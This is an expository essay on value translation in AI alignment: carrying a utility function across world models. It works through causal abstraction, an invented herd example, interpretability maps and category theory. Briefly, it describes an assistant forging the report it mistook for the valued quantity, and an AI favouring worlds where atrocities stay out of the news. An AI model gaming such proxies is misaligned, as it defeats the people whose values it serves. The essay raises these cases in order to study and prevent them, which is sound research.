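# Carrying values between world models: alternatives to causal models built from variables

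## What is value translation, and how would a causal model made of variables do it?

An agent that plans needs a model of the world and a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the model can describe, with higher numbers for better states. The utility function is defined in the model's own terms, which causes problems when the model changes. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A herdsman's ontology might contain cattle, illness and weather, while a biochemist's contains proteins and cells but no cows. Someone who cares about a cow and wants to plan with the biochemist's model has to restate that care in terms of cells. Value translation is the task of taking a utility function in one ontology and finding the corresponding utility function in another. A person whose understanding of physics improves would face the same problem,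 but it has drawn attention mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because such systems may come to model the world very differently from the people they serve.

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) considers an idealised agent that keeps a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most of what this agent values is represented by latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. People, for example, infer trees, cars and the happiness of strangers from light and sound, and their values concern the things they infer. The problem is to take a utility function over the latent variables of one model and find the equivalent function, if there is one, in a model with a different ontology.

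Value translation is difficult because people's values are about the world itself but are defined in terms of their own models. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, whatever they believe happened and even if they never find out. But some terms in a person's model refer to nothing, as in a wish that ghosts be happy. An assistant that plans with the person's model inherits its mistakes, while one that plans with a better model may find that the utility function is undefined in that model. Wentworth does not think every term has this problem. Trees follow a repeating pattern, so examining one tells an observer something about others, and even an alien with a very different model would have reason to pick the pattern out.

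Next, we need to specify what kind of mathematical object a world model is (its formal substrate). A causal model made of variables is the obvious candidate, because Wentworth's agent already has one and we have a developed theory of how one such model can summarise another.

### Variables, equations and interventions

An invented example, the herd example, illustrates the definitions. A warden looks after two animals. X1 equals 1 if the first animal is healthy and 0 if it is ill, and X2 does the same for the second. Their total is S = X1 + X2. A visitor inspects the herd and files a report Y, which is favourable (Y = 1) with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when S is 0, 1 or 2. Each animal is healthy with probability one half, independently of the other.

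A variable is a quantity with a fixed set of possible values. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) gives a compact definition of a structural causal model with four parts: the variables of interest, a noise variable for each of them, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. For the herd, X1 and X2 copy two fair coin flips. The noise behind the report, U, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equation sets Y to 1 whenever U is below 0.1 + 0.4(X1 + X2). All the randomness is in the noise, so once the coins have landed and U has a value, the equations determine everything else.

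The equations also determine a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) draw an arrow from one variable to another when changing the first, with all the rest held constant, can change what the second one's equation returns. The herd's graph has arrows from X1 and X2 to Y.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a vet performs the intervention do(X1 = 1) by curing the first animal for certain, the chance of a favourable report rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. If the warden performs do(Y = 1) by forging a favourable report, the animals are as likely to be ill as before. Seeing a genuine favourable report, without intervening, raises the probability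 that the first animal is healthy from 0.5 to 0.7, by Bayes' rule.

The difference between forging a report and seeing what it describes matters to anyone who values a latent variable. An assistant that mistook the report for what the person values would forge it every time. *The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example, in which an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds, asks them for a ranking, and ends up favouring worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

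The last notion is conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of the two doesn't change the probabilities of the other. If nothing else is known, a favourable report has probability 0.7 when the first animal is healthy and 0.3 when it is ill. But for someone who knows that S = 1, the probability is 0.5 whichever animal is the healthy one, so Y is independent of X1 given S. Conditioning can also create a dependence. The two animals' health is initially independent, but given S = 1, one must be ill if the other is healthy. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of every variable that is not one of its effects. A causal graph therefore implies a list of conditional independences. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, treats this condition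 as the main support of the theory that connects causal graphs to probabilities.

### When one causal model summarises another

Now imagine a second model of the same herd, kept by an inspectorate that has never distinguished the animals. It has two variables, S and Y. S takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and Y equals 1 whenever U is below 0.1 + 0.4S. An abstraction map, τ, sends each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. Here

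τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y).

What would make the coarse model a faithful summary? The usual answer starts from the "exact transformation" of Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Besides τ it needs a second map, ω, which sends detailed interventions to coarse ones. The condition is that for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_detailed under i) = P_coarse under ω(i),

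where the left side is the distribution over coarse states that results from running the detailed model under i and then applying τ to the outcome. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the equation as two routes that must end at the same place. One can intervene and then abstract, or abstract the intervention first and then intervene. Take the intervention that makes the first animal healthy and the second ill. By the first route the detailed model gives a favourable report with probability 0.5, and τ relabels the state of the herd as S = 1. By the second route ω turns the intervention into do(S = 1), and the coarse model again gives 0.5.

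Exact transformation is a good test only with further restrictions. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models, each of which is an exact transformation of the other. They allow no intervention except doing nothing, put all the probability on a single setting of the noise, and let τ send every state to the one state that the other model produces. To rule out such cases, they require the match to hold for every distribution over the noise, require τ to reach every coarse state, and let τ determine ω. On their rule, a detailed intervention has a coarse counterpart when the states compatible with it map exactly onto the states compatible with some coarse intervention. Setting the variables for both animals meets this condition. Curing the first animal alone leaves S at either 1 or 2, and no coarse intervention does that, so do(X1 = 1) has no counterpart. Their own example is an election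 with 99 voters in three groups. The coarse model keeps only group totals, so it is unclear which coarse intervention should match a change in one voter's vote.

Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in their sequence, and the one they expect to be the most useful. It requires every coarse intervention to have a detailed counterpart. It also requires a division of the detailed variables into separate blocks, so that each coarse variable is a function of its own block alone. One further block may hold variables that the coarse model drops. The herd example qualifies, because S depends on the block {X1, X2} and Y on the block {Y}. A falling object does not qualify if the detailed variables are mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse ones are kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Both coarse variables depend on mass, so no such division into blocks exists.

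Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the block structure follows almost automatically once every coarse intervention has a counterpart. Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of their work, suspecting that constructive abstraction cannot handle a real change of ontology. Wentworth's first counterexample, a fluid made of colliding particles, did not work, so Wentworth replaced it with one in which a variable inside the model scrambles the order of the others. If the suspicion is right, constructive abstraction, the cleanest definition in the theory, covers the less interesting cases of value translation. The herd is an easy case, so it is a fair place to look for problems.

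Geiger and colleagues show that every block-by-block map breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation drops variables. A variable merge replaces several variables with one whose values are all their combinations. A value merge combines some of those values into one. For the herd, a variable merge turns X1 and X2 into one variable with four values, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), without losing information. All the loss comes from the value merge, which combines (1,0) and (0,1).

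*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) states the standard requirement, called the abstract invariance condition, that a map may merge two values of the detailed variables only if their downstream effects agree. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, with LDL, which raises it, so "set total cholesterol to 200" has no definite effect. The inspectorate's model of the herd satisfies the condition, since (1,0) and (0,1) both lead to a favourable report with probability 0.5, so by this standard it is a valid causal abstraction.

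### Three wardens

Suppose the herd has had three wardens. The first valued the total number of healthy animals, S. The second valued X1, the health of one particular animal. The third valued health only if it was reached without sedation. The first two wardens see the states of the herd as follows.

| X1 | X2 | S | Chance of a favourable report | First warden's utility | Second warden's utility |
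|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |

The first warden's utility function in the coarse model is u(s) = s. To carry it into the detailed model, we apply τ and then u, which gives u(τ(x1, x2, y)) = x1 + x2, a function of the detailed state. This works for any utility function over coarse states, including that of a warden who values only the outcome in which both animals are healthy. It also preserves choices, because both models give every coarse state the same probability under every matched intervention, and therefore give every matched plan the same expected utility.

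The second warden's utility, u(x1, x2, y) = x1, is defined on the detailed model and has to be translated in the other direction, into the coarse one. A coarse version would be a function v with v(τ(x1, x2, y)) = x1 for every state. For the same report y, (x1, x2) = (1, 0) requires v to equal 1 at S = 1, while (0, 1) requires it to equal 0 there, so no such function exists. In general, a utility function over detailed states has an exact coarse version only if it gives equal utility to any two states that τ merges, and this warden gives two merged states the highest and lowest utilities on the scale. The coarse model still gives the correct probabilities of S and Y under every intervention it can express. An abstraction can therefore preserve every prediction and still lose a value, because the invariance condition compares the effects of merged states, not how anyone ranks them.

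Averaging utility over the detailed states behind a coarse value gives the right expectation as long as nobody influences which of those states occurs, but it can fail when someone does. Xia and Bareinboim handle merges that break the invariance condition by treating the coarse value as a distribution over the detailed values behind it, and one could do the same with utility. Given S = 1, the first animal is the healthy one half the time, so the second warden's coarse utility would be 0.5. But a keeper with one dose of medicine can choose which animal gets better. Both ways of using the dose come out as do(S = 1), so the coarse model rates each at 0.5, although one is worth 1 to the warden and the other 0.

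If the inspectorate is working for the second warden, it should have kept X1 as a separate variable. Saying so doesn't help much, because the reason comes from the warden's preferences, whereas the theory gives causal grounds for merging states. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* offers no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations that a model admits. In value translation, the second model also often belongs to someone else, who has already decided which states to merge.

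The third warden's problem is already in the detailed model, because nothing in the table records how an animal came to be healthy. One can add variables Z1 and Z2, equal to 1 for a sedated animal, with arrows into X1 and X2, and let the utility be X1(1 − Z1) + X2(1 − Z2). If the visitor cannot tell a sedated animal from any other, the report still depends on S alone, and the coarse model predicts it correctly. But S = 2 now covers both a herd worth 2 to this warden and a herd worth nothing.

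A utility function can depend on upstream variables like this without any formal problem. Vassend attaches utilities to causal graphs, defines the value of x given y as u(x, y) − u(y), and proposes that once a variable's direct effects are given, its value should not depend on anything else except its causes. Vassend makes the exception for causes deliberately, so the principle does not require the strict consequentialist view that a state's history stops mattering once the state has come about. The third warden can therefore value health given no sedation at 1 and health given sedation at 0. Two extra variables are enough when the only question is whether each animal had the drug, but a warden who cares about the whole course of treatment needs a variable for every step, and someone has to list those variables before the treatment begins.

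## What do models made of variables fail to capture about values?

The second and third wardens' problems are among eight obstructions, or ways that a map between variables can fail to translate a value. Some arise because the format requires a fixed list of variables joined by a graph. Others would arise when comparing two world models of any kind.

### What a fixed list of variables leaves out

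People often value things at several levels at once. A warden might care about the total number of healthy animals and give a little extra weight to the first animal. The natural model for this warden would contain the health of each animal (X1 and X2), the total (S) and a report (Y), but a total and its parts cannot share one faithful causal graph, because the parts determine the total exactly. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes traces most of the theory of causal graphs to two assumptions: the causal Markov condition, and faithfulness, which rules out any independence that the Markov condition does not imply. The four-variable model violates faithfulness because the report is independent of the total given both animals, and independent of the animals given the total, and no graph that connects the report to the herd implies both facts. The model also allows impossible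 interventions, since any combination of variables can be set, including X1 = 0, X2 = 0 and S = 2, which would mean that both animals are sick and two are healthy. For the herd, these problems are easy to avoid by dropping S and writing X1 + X2 wherever the total matters, but someone who cares about a friend and also about the friend's liver has no such formula for the friend.

The choice of variables is itself undetermined. Let D equal 1 when the two animals are in the same condition and 0 when they differ. The pair (X1, D) describes the same four states as (X1, X2), and D, like X2, is a fair coin flip independent of X1. The report Y provides a hint against D, because Y happens to be independent of D and a graph with an arrow from D to Y does not imply that independence. But if the chance of a favourable report with two healthy animals were 0.8 instead of 0.9, both pairs would give faithful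 graphs. The two models would still disagree about interventions. Suppose both animals are ill and someone performs do(X1 = 1). In the (X1, X2) model, X2 stays the same, so only one animal ends up healthy, whereas in the (X1, D) model, D stays the same, so both do. The first warden would therefore rate the same intervention at 1 under the first model and 2 under the second.

The definition of exact transformation does not settle which variables to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that any one-to-one relabelling of a model's states is an exact transformation if we also redefine which operations count as interventions. Their example is a circuit that checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs match, then compares the two answers. The same circuit can equally well be described as a model that checks the first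 pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. In the herd example, we have good reason to prefer X2 to D because a vet can treat one animal without touching the other. That reason comes from knowing what vets can do, and an alien model of the herd might start from different operations.

A third difficulty is that populations change. A structural causal model fixes its variables in advance, which also fixes the domain of any map τ defined on its states. If a calf is born, the first warden presumably wants its health to count, but the model has no X3. The modeller can reserve spare variables with a value for "does not exist", but must then guess the largest possible herd and decide which variable each newcomer gets. This works badly when individuals merge or split. If an embryo divides into twins, the model doesn't determine which twin gets the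 original's variable, and a utility function attached to that variable will favour whichever twin does.

Values can also depend on history, as the third warden's did. The obstruction arises whenever an agent ranks two courses of events differently even though they end in the same state. Standard abstractions tend to discard the history that distinguishes them. For instance, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues give an exact transformation that takes a process unfolding over time and keeps only the values its variables eventually settle on. The resulting model predicts the end state correctly under every matched intervention, but it omits how the animals got there, which the third warden cares about.

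### Ambiguous interventions

An intervention is ambiguous when it sets a coarse variable without settling the detailed variables that make the difference. "Set S to 1" does not specify which animal is to be healthy. The standard example is total cholesterol, and Xia and Bareinboim work it out with numbers. In their simplified model HDL and LDL are each either low (0) or high (1). A person develops heart disease with probability 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Total cholesterol is the sum, TC = HDL + LDL, so TC = 1 covers two cases:

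- HDL = 0 and LDL = 1, where the risk is 0.9;
- HDL = 1 and LDL = 0, where the risk is 0.1.

Two careful trials that each raise total cholesterol (TC) from 0 to 1 could disagree. If the diet in one raises LDL, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and if the diet in the other raises HDL, the risk stays at 0.1. A coarse model can give only one risk under do(TC = 1), so it cannot match both trials. The herd example also has two binary variables and their sum, but it avoids this problem only because the visitor's report treats the two animals alike.

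The abstract invariance condition makes this exact. Take any two detailed states v and v′ that τ merges, so that τ(v) = τ(v′). Let f compute the detailed variables from their causes and the noise u. The condition requires

τ(f(v, u)) = τ(f(v′, u)) for every setting of the noise u.

This condition is stricter than requiring equal probabilities, because the outcomes have to agree case by case. It can also protect values that someone has written into the model. Suppose the herd model includes a variable W, with the equation W = X1, to represent the second warden's utility. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have different effects on W, so merging them breaks the condition, just as summing HDL and LDL does. This works only if whoever builds the abstraction already knows the value and can express it in the detailed model, but identifying and expressing the value is a large part of what value translation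 was supposed to do.

Xia and Bareinboim themselves relax the condition. They split each detailed variable into a part that the coarse model keeps and a remainder that becomes part of the noise. A coarse intervention is then a random draw from the detailed interventions it could stand for. They call the result a projected abstraction. Suppose two companies each sell two cheap insurance plans, one that pays out on 90% of claims and one that pays out on 10%. The first company sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, and the second company does the reverse. For a customer of the first company, "choose a cheap plan" leads to an approved claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a customer of the second, the probability is 0.26. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan it sells. The coarse model needs an extra arrow from company to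 approval, because the company's name carries information about which plan "cheap" refers to.

The weights in that draw matter a lot, and Xia and Bareinboim consider several ways to set them. Always picking one plan, or the best or worst case, seems arbitrary. Using the plan that the customer would have bought anyway gives no answer for people who would have bought an expensive one, and it introduces hidden common causes that make effects harder to estimate. Equal weights don't account for one plan being much more common than the other. Xia and Bareinboim choose to weight each detailed value by its frequency given the variable's causes, with an adjustment for hidden common causes. They prove that with these weights, one can always construct a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every question that can be expressed in the coarse variables, including counterfactual questions.

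This repair works for prediction, but it helps less with values because the weights describe how people have chosen so far. Averaging failed with the keeper's single dose of medicine for the same reason. A customer who reads the contracts can choose the good plan from either company and have a 90% chance of approval, but a planner using the coarse model would still rate the second company's cheap plans at 0.26 and avoid them.

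### Too many fitting maps

Ambiguous interventions leave a coarse description with too many detailed meanings. The map between two models can also be ambiguous, even when both are equally detailed. Suppose a second agency keeps a model of the herd as detailed as the warden's, with variables A and B for the animals. Matching X1 to A and X2 to B preserves every probability and every intervention, and so does matching X1 to B and X2 to A, but one of these maps gives the second warden the wrong animal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, in general, a pair of causal models can have several alignment maps between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not even show where in the detailed model a coarse variable is located.

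The number of maps that fit depends on how complicated the maps are allowed to be. An example comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher guesses that a network follows some algorithm, writes the algorithm as a small causal model, and looks for a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be any reversible function.

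The test runs the network on two inputs and uses the map to rewrite its internal state in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the algorithm. It replaces the values of those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, reverses the map, and lets the network finish the first run. It also makes the same swap in the algorithm. "Interchange intervention accuracy" is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

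Sutter and colleagues proved that some reversible map gives a perfect score for any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
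- the network solves the task.

The problem is that the second and third assumptions let an unrestricted map do the algorithm's computation. If a layer's state identifies the input, the map can compute from it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. If every output is reachable, the map can send each swapped combination back to a state that produces the right answer.

The experiments suggest that such maps are also easy to find. In one task, a small three-layer network received four vectors and had to determine whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, accuracy for two of the three candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, accuracy did not fall, and the most complex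 maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Another task used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Only the two larger models of the four learned to name the recipient, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. Untrained models do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so a match is possible even where the theorem does not apply. The exception was an algorithm in the first task that merely copies the first vector before computing the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps having too little capacity.

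To apply this to value translation, we can put the person's model in place of the algorithm and an AI system's model in place of the network. If any map between the two models is allowed, finding one that passes every test is no evidence that the AI system represents what the person cares about.

### What would justify restricting the maps?

Allowing only simple maps restores some content. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. But requiring linear maps would be justified only if networks stored all information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Assuming linearity is also circular when the aim is to find out how a network stores information. Sutter and colleagues admit that the results incline them towards linear maps and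 that they cannot formally justify this preference. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Linear maps may be too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows this rule, but rotating a model's internal state and then linearly adjusting just two coordinates made the model appear to follow it. The map joined a direction that distinguishes the subject's gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever two such directions exist and the states are well enough separated, and it proves a similar result for rotations alone under stricter conditions. In the experiments, rotations alone did not align the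 features consistently.

The same kind of map also found a more plausible variable, "carry the one", in a language model doing two-digit addition, but this candidate failed too. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this doesn't prove that the model never used those dimensions, but it seems very unlikely that addition depended on them.

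Requiring a map to generalise is a better restriction than requiring it to be linear, because it does not assume anything about how the network stores information. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about implementation and representation are best studied together with questions about generalisation and prediction. One of the Pythia experiments supports this view, since the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. But maps fitted to random networks also scored highly on held-out examples, so a map can pass a test of generalisation if the test stays close to the training data. An AI system's plans may lead to situations that no test has covered, and a translated value has to work in those situations.

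No restriction of this sort helps the second warden, because a map that swaps the two animals is as simple as one that doesn't, is also linear, and generalises perfectly. The second warden needs further information, such as an ear tag recorded in both models. The swap is harmless for the first warden because it leaves X1 + X2 unchanged. Translating values therefore requires only that all the maps that fit yield the same translated utility function, which is a weaker condition than requiring that only one map fit.

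### Nothing to compare, or nothing to find

An ear tag helps because both models describe it. In the network experiments, the network and the algorithm received the same inputs and chose among the same outputs, and Sutter and colleagues required every map to leave these fixed. The obstruction of no shared observations arises when two models share nothing like this. In the herd example, the only shared observation is the report. Suppose the other agency's model has a variable with the same behaviour as Y, but nobody knows which of its values means "favourable". A map could then swap healthy with ill and favourable with unfavourable. A herd with S healthy animals becomes one with 2 − S, and the chance of a report labelled favourable becomes 1 − (0.1 + 0.4S) = 0.1 + 0.4(2 − S), which is what the original model gives for 2 − S healthy animals. Every probability matches, and so does every intervention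 once its values are swapped too. Under this map, the first warden's utility function rewards sick animals. Agreeing on what counts as a favourable report would rule out this map.

The last obstruction arises when the new ontology contains nothing that corresponds to the thing valued. A warden who cared about each animal's vital spirit would find no such variable in a vet's model, however detailed. An unrestricted search for maps makes this harder to notice, because it tends to return a map even when there is no counterpart to find. For example, it has achieved perfect scores on untrained language models.

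### Which obstructions come from the variable format?

The table gives a test for each obstruction, and asks whether a change of formal substrate could be enough to remove it.

| Obstruction | A framework removes it if | Due to the variable format? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dependence between levels | one model can hold a total and its parts, with consistent independences and interventions | Yes |
| Undetermined choice of variables | something other than the modeller's taste selects the variables, or the results hold for every choice | Partly |
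| Changing population | worlds in one model can contain different numbers of objects, and utility can range over whichever exist | Yes |
| Dependence on history | utility can rank whole courses of events, and translation preserves the ranking, without an advance list of steps | Partly |
| Ambiguous interventions | all ways of carrying out a coarse intervention have the same utility, or differ by no more than a known amount | No |
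| Too many fitting maps | all maps that pass the test yield the same translated utility function | No |
| No shared observations | a match is provable without them, or a theorem states how much sharing is enough | No |
| Missing counterpart | the method detects that nothing corresponds, and supplies a rule for what to value instead | No |

Two of these failures are only partly due to using variables. Any kind of model has basic parts that someone must choose, so giving up variables may just move that choice elsewhere. For history, the only problem with using variables is that someone must list the steps beforehand.

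The last four problems would arise in any format. Interventions become ambiguous wherever a coarse model merges states that someone ranks differently, and a model that merged nothing would be no simpler than the world. A richer format can reduce the number of maps that fit, because each map must preserve more structure, but it cannot distinguish two things that play exactly the same role in that structure. Changing the format also cannot give one agent observations that only the other has, or add things to a physicist's model that it leaves out, such as ghosts.

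## What does category theory add to causal abstraction?

Category theory studies how processes combine and how one system of processes maps onto another. Research on causal abstraction has produced several closely related definitions, including exact transformation and constructive abstraction, but researchers don't agree on when to use each one. Category theory provides a common language that makes the definitions easier to compare. For value translation, it also specifies precisely what a map between models must preserve and how much error can result from chaining several maps together.

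### Wires, boxes and tables

A category consists of objects and of processes that lead from one object to another. Two processes can run in sequence if the first one's output is the second one's input, and every object has an identity process that changes nothing. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, work mainly in a category whose objects are finite sets. A process from one set to another, which they call a channel, is a table that gives each output a probability for each input. The herd's report is a channel from the four states of the two animals to the two values of Y. Call its matrix K:

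| | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Y = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each column of a channel's matrix adds up to 1. To run one channel after another, we multiply their matrices. Channels can also run side by side independently, and then their probabilities multiply. A probability distribution is a channel with no input, so its matrix is a single column.

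String diagrams show all this with a wire for each object and a box for each process, read from bottom to top. In a Markov category, every wire can also split into two copies or end. Ending a wire means ignoring a variable, as in ordinary probability. We call a process deterministic if copying its output has the same effect as copying its input and running the process on each copy. A coin flip is not deterministic, because two copies of one result always match, whereas two separate flips may differ.

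We can now separate a causal model's graph from its numbers. The herd's graph becomes three boxes. Each animal has a box with no input, and the report has a box that takes both animals as inputs. By joining these boxes and copying or ending wires, we can draw any number of diagrams, which form a category. A functor is a map between categories that respects composition, so we can find the image of a large diagram by assembling the images of its parts. The herd model is a functor from diagrams to channels. It sends the wire X1 to the set {0, 1}, each animal's box to the column (½, ½), and the report's box to K. These choices fix the channel for every other diagram, including the diagram for the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y.

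Interventions are edits to the diagram. To set both animals' health from outside, we delete their boxes and leave the two wires open as inputs, without choosing values yet. Lorenz and Tull argue that the essence of an intervention is this edit, not a particular setting such as do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0).

### The herd as a square

The inspectorate's coarse model has a box for S, with the column (¼, ½, ¼), and a box for the report. The report's matrix, C, has the entries 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in its row for Y = 1. Relating this model to the detailed one takes two ingredients. The first is a functor, π, that translates coarse diagrams into detailed ones. It replaces the wire S with the pair of wires X1 and X2, the box for S with the two animals' boxes side by side, and the coarse report box with the detailed one. The second is the abstraction map τ, which has one part for each coarse wire. For Y it does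 nothing, and for S it is the matrix T:

| | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are now two ways to get probabilities from a coarse diagram. We can evaluate it in the coarse model, or translate it with π and evaluate the result in the detailed model. τ is a natural transformation between these two functors if, for every box, translating the inputs and then computing gives the same result as computing and then translating the output. For the report box, the condition is

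K = C T.

In the row for Y = 1, the left side is (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9). On the right side, multiplying (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) by T repeats the middle entry, which gives the same row. The condition also holds for the S box, since T turns the uniform distribution over the four states into (¼, ½, ¼). Mathematicians draw such a condition as a square of four arrows, which commutes when both routes around it give the same result. Because functors preserve composition, checking these two boxes covers every diagram built from them.

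The square commutes because the report depends only on S. Suppose instead that the visitor slightly favours the first animal, so that the chance of a favourable report is 0.6 for (1,0) and 0.4 for (0,1). The detailed row is now (0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9), while the coarse route still gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which differs by 0.1 in each of the two middle columns. No other coarse model would have a smaller maximum error, because it must use the same number for both columns, and 0.5 is midway between 0.6 and 0.4.

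### Choosing what to preserve

The partial visitor's herd still matches the coarse model if nobody intervenes. In that case, (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely, so a favourable report has probability 0.5 when S = 1, and the joint distribution of S and Y is the same as in the coarse model. The two differ only when someone sets the animals' health. Whether the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one therefore depends on which questions we use it to answer.

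Lorenz and Tull build this dependence into their definition. Each of their models comes with a list of queries, which are processes with stated inputs and outputs that someone wants to compute. One query might be "What is the distribution of S and Y?" and another "What is the distribution of S and Y if S is set from outside?" An abstraction is a natural transformation between the queries of two models, and there are two kinds.

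A downward abstraction assigns a detailed query to every coarse one. For the herd, "set S" becomes "set X1 and X2", with the values left open. An upward abstraction assigns coarse queries to detailed ones, and usually deals with specific interventions. It sends both do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) to do(S = 1). Some detailed interventions, such as curing the first animal alone, may have no coarse counterpart, but every coarse query must have at least one detailed counterpart. If τ reaches every coarse value, filling in particular values in a downward abstraction gives an upward one. Lorenz and Tull say that earlier work on causal abstraction used only the upward kind, which they attribute to a focus on specific interventions. They consider the downward kind more fundamental.

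Most of the existing definitions turn out to differ only in their queries:

| Definition | Queries to preserve | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | a chosen list of specific interventions | upward |
| Constructive abstraction | setting any group of coarse variables from outside | downward |
| Interchange abstraction | giving variables the values they would have had on other inputs | downward |
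| Counterfactual abstraction | outcomes of several interventions under the same noise | downward |

Interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction because it tests only those internal states that some input produces. The network experiments by Sutter and colleagues used swaps of this kind after rewriting the network's state in new coordinates. Lorenz and Tull also cover that case, by composing a reversible change of coordinates with an ordinary interchange abstraction. They require that the graph in the new coordinates has no cycles and that inputs map to inputs. But they do not limit how complicated the change of coordinates can be, so the problem of unrestricted maps remains.

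Changes of coordinates are also relevant to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that block structure follows almost automatically once every coarse intervention has a counterpart. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) proposes counterexamples in which the concepts of interest are directions at an angle to a space's axes, so no concept corresponds to a block of variables. These examples probably leave the conjecture open, because they intervene on directions, while the conjecture assumes that detailed interventions set individual variables. Lorenz and Tull likewise say their own results on general interventions do not yet settle it.

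### Models without copying

These definitions don't require the detailed model to consist of ordinary random variables. Lorenz and Tull extend them to quantum circuits, in which wires carry quantum states. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so these circuits have no copying operation and some causal queries need replacements. To replace "set this variable", Lorenz and Tull propose opening the circuit at a wire and feeding in any state. They also define interchange queries, but only for groups of variables in which none is downstream of another.

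One example is a quantum circuit that guesses where someone took a photograph. The hypothesis is that it identifies the weather and the type of road, infers the country from these, and then guesses the location. To test this, one looks for an abstraction from the circuit to a small classical model, and each choice of queries gives a different test. The weakest test requires only that the circuit and the model make the same guesses. In the interchange test, the experimenter replaces the state on the circuit's road-type wires with the state that a second photograph produces there. The guess should change just as it does when the classical model receives the second photograph's road type. The strongest test requires a measurement that reads the road type off those wires for every quantum state, including states that no photograph produces.

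The paper reports no experiments on these proposals. Lorenz and Tull also warn that forcing a circuit to fit a classical model may remove the quantum effects that made the circuit useful. This work is interesting for value translation because a coarse variable such as road type can have an exact meaning in a model where nothing has a definite value until someone measures it.

### Matching mechanism by mechanism

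Mechanism-level abstraction is stricter because it compares the models' parts as well as their answers. Each coarse mechanism corresponds to a diagram of detailed mechanisms, and each pair must satisfy its own commuting square. These diagrams must also fit together into the correct detailed diagram for every intervention.

Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction has this stronger property exactly when its blocks pass a test on the detailed graph. For each coarse variable V, let α(V) contain every detailed variable from which a directed path leads into V's block without passing through the blocks of V's direct causes. The block itself counts as part of α(V). The test depends on which diagrams count as equal:

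- If all mechanisms are deterministic, α(V) must not overlap any other coarse variable's block.
- If mechanisms can be random, no two of the α sets may overlap.
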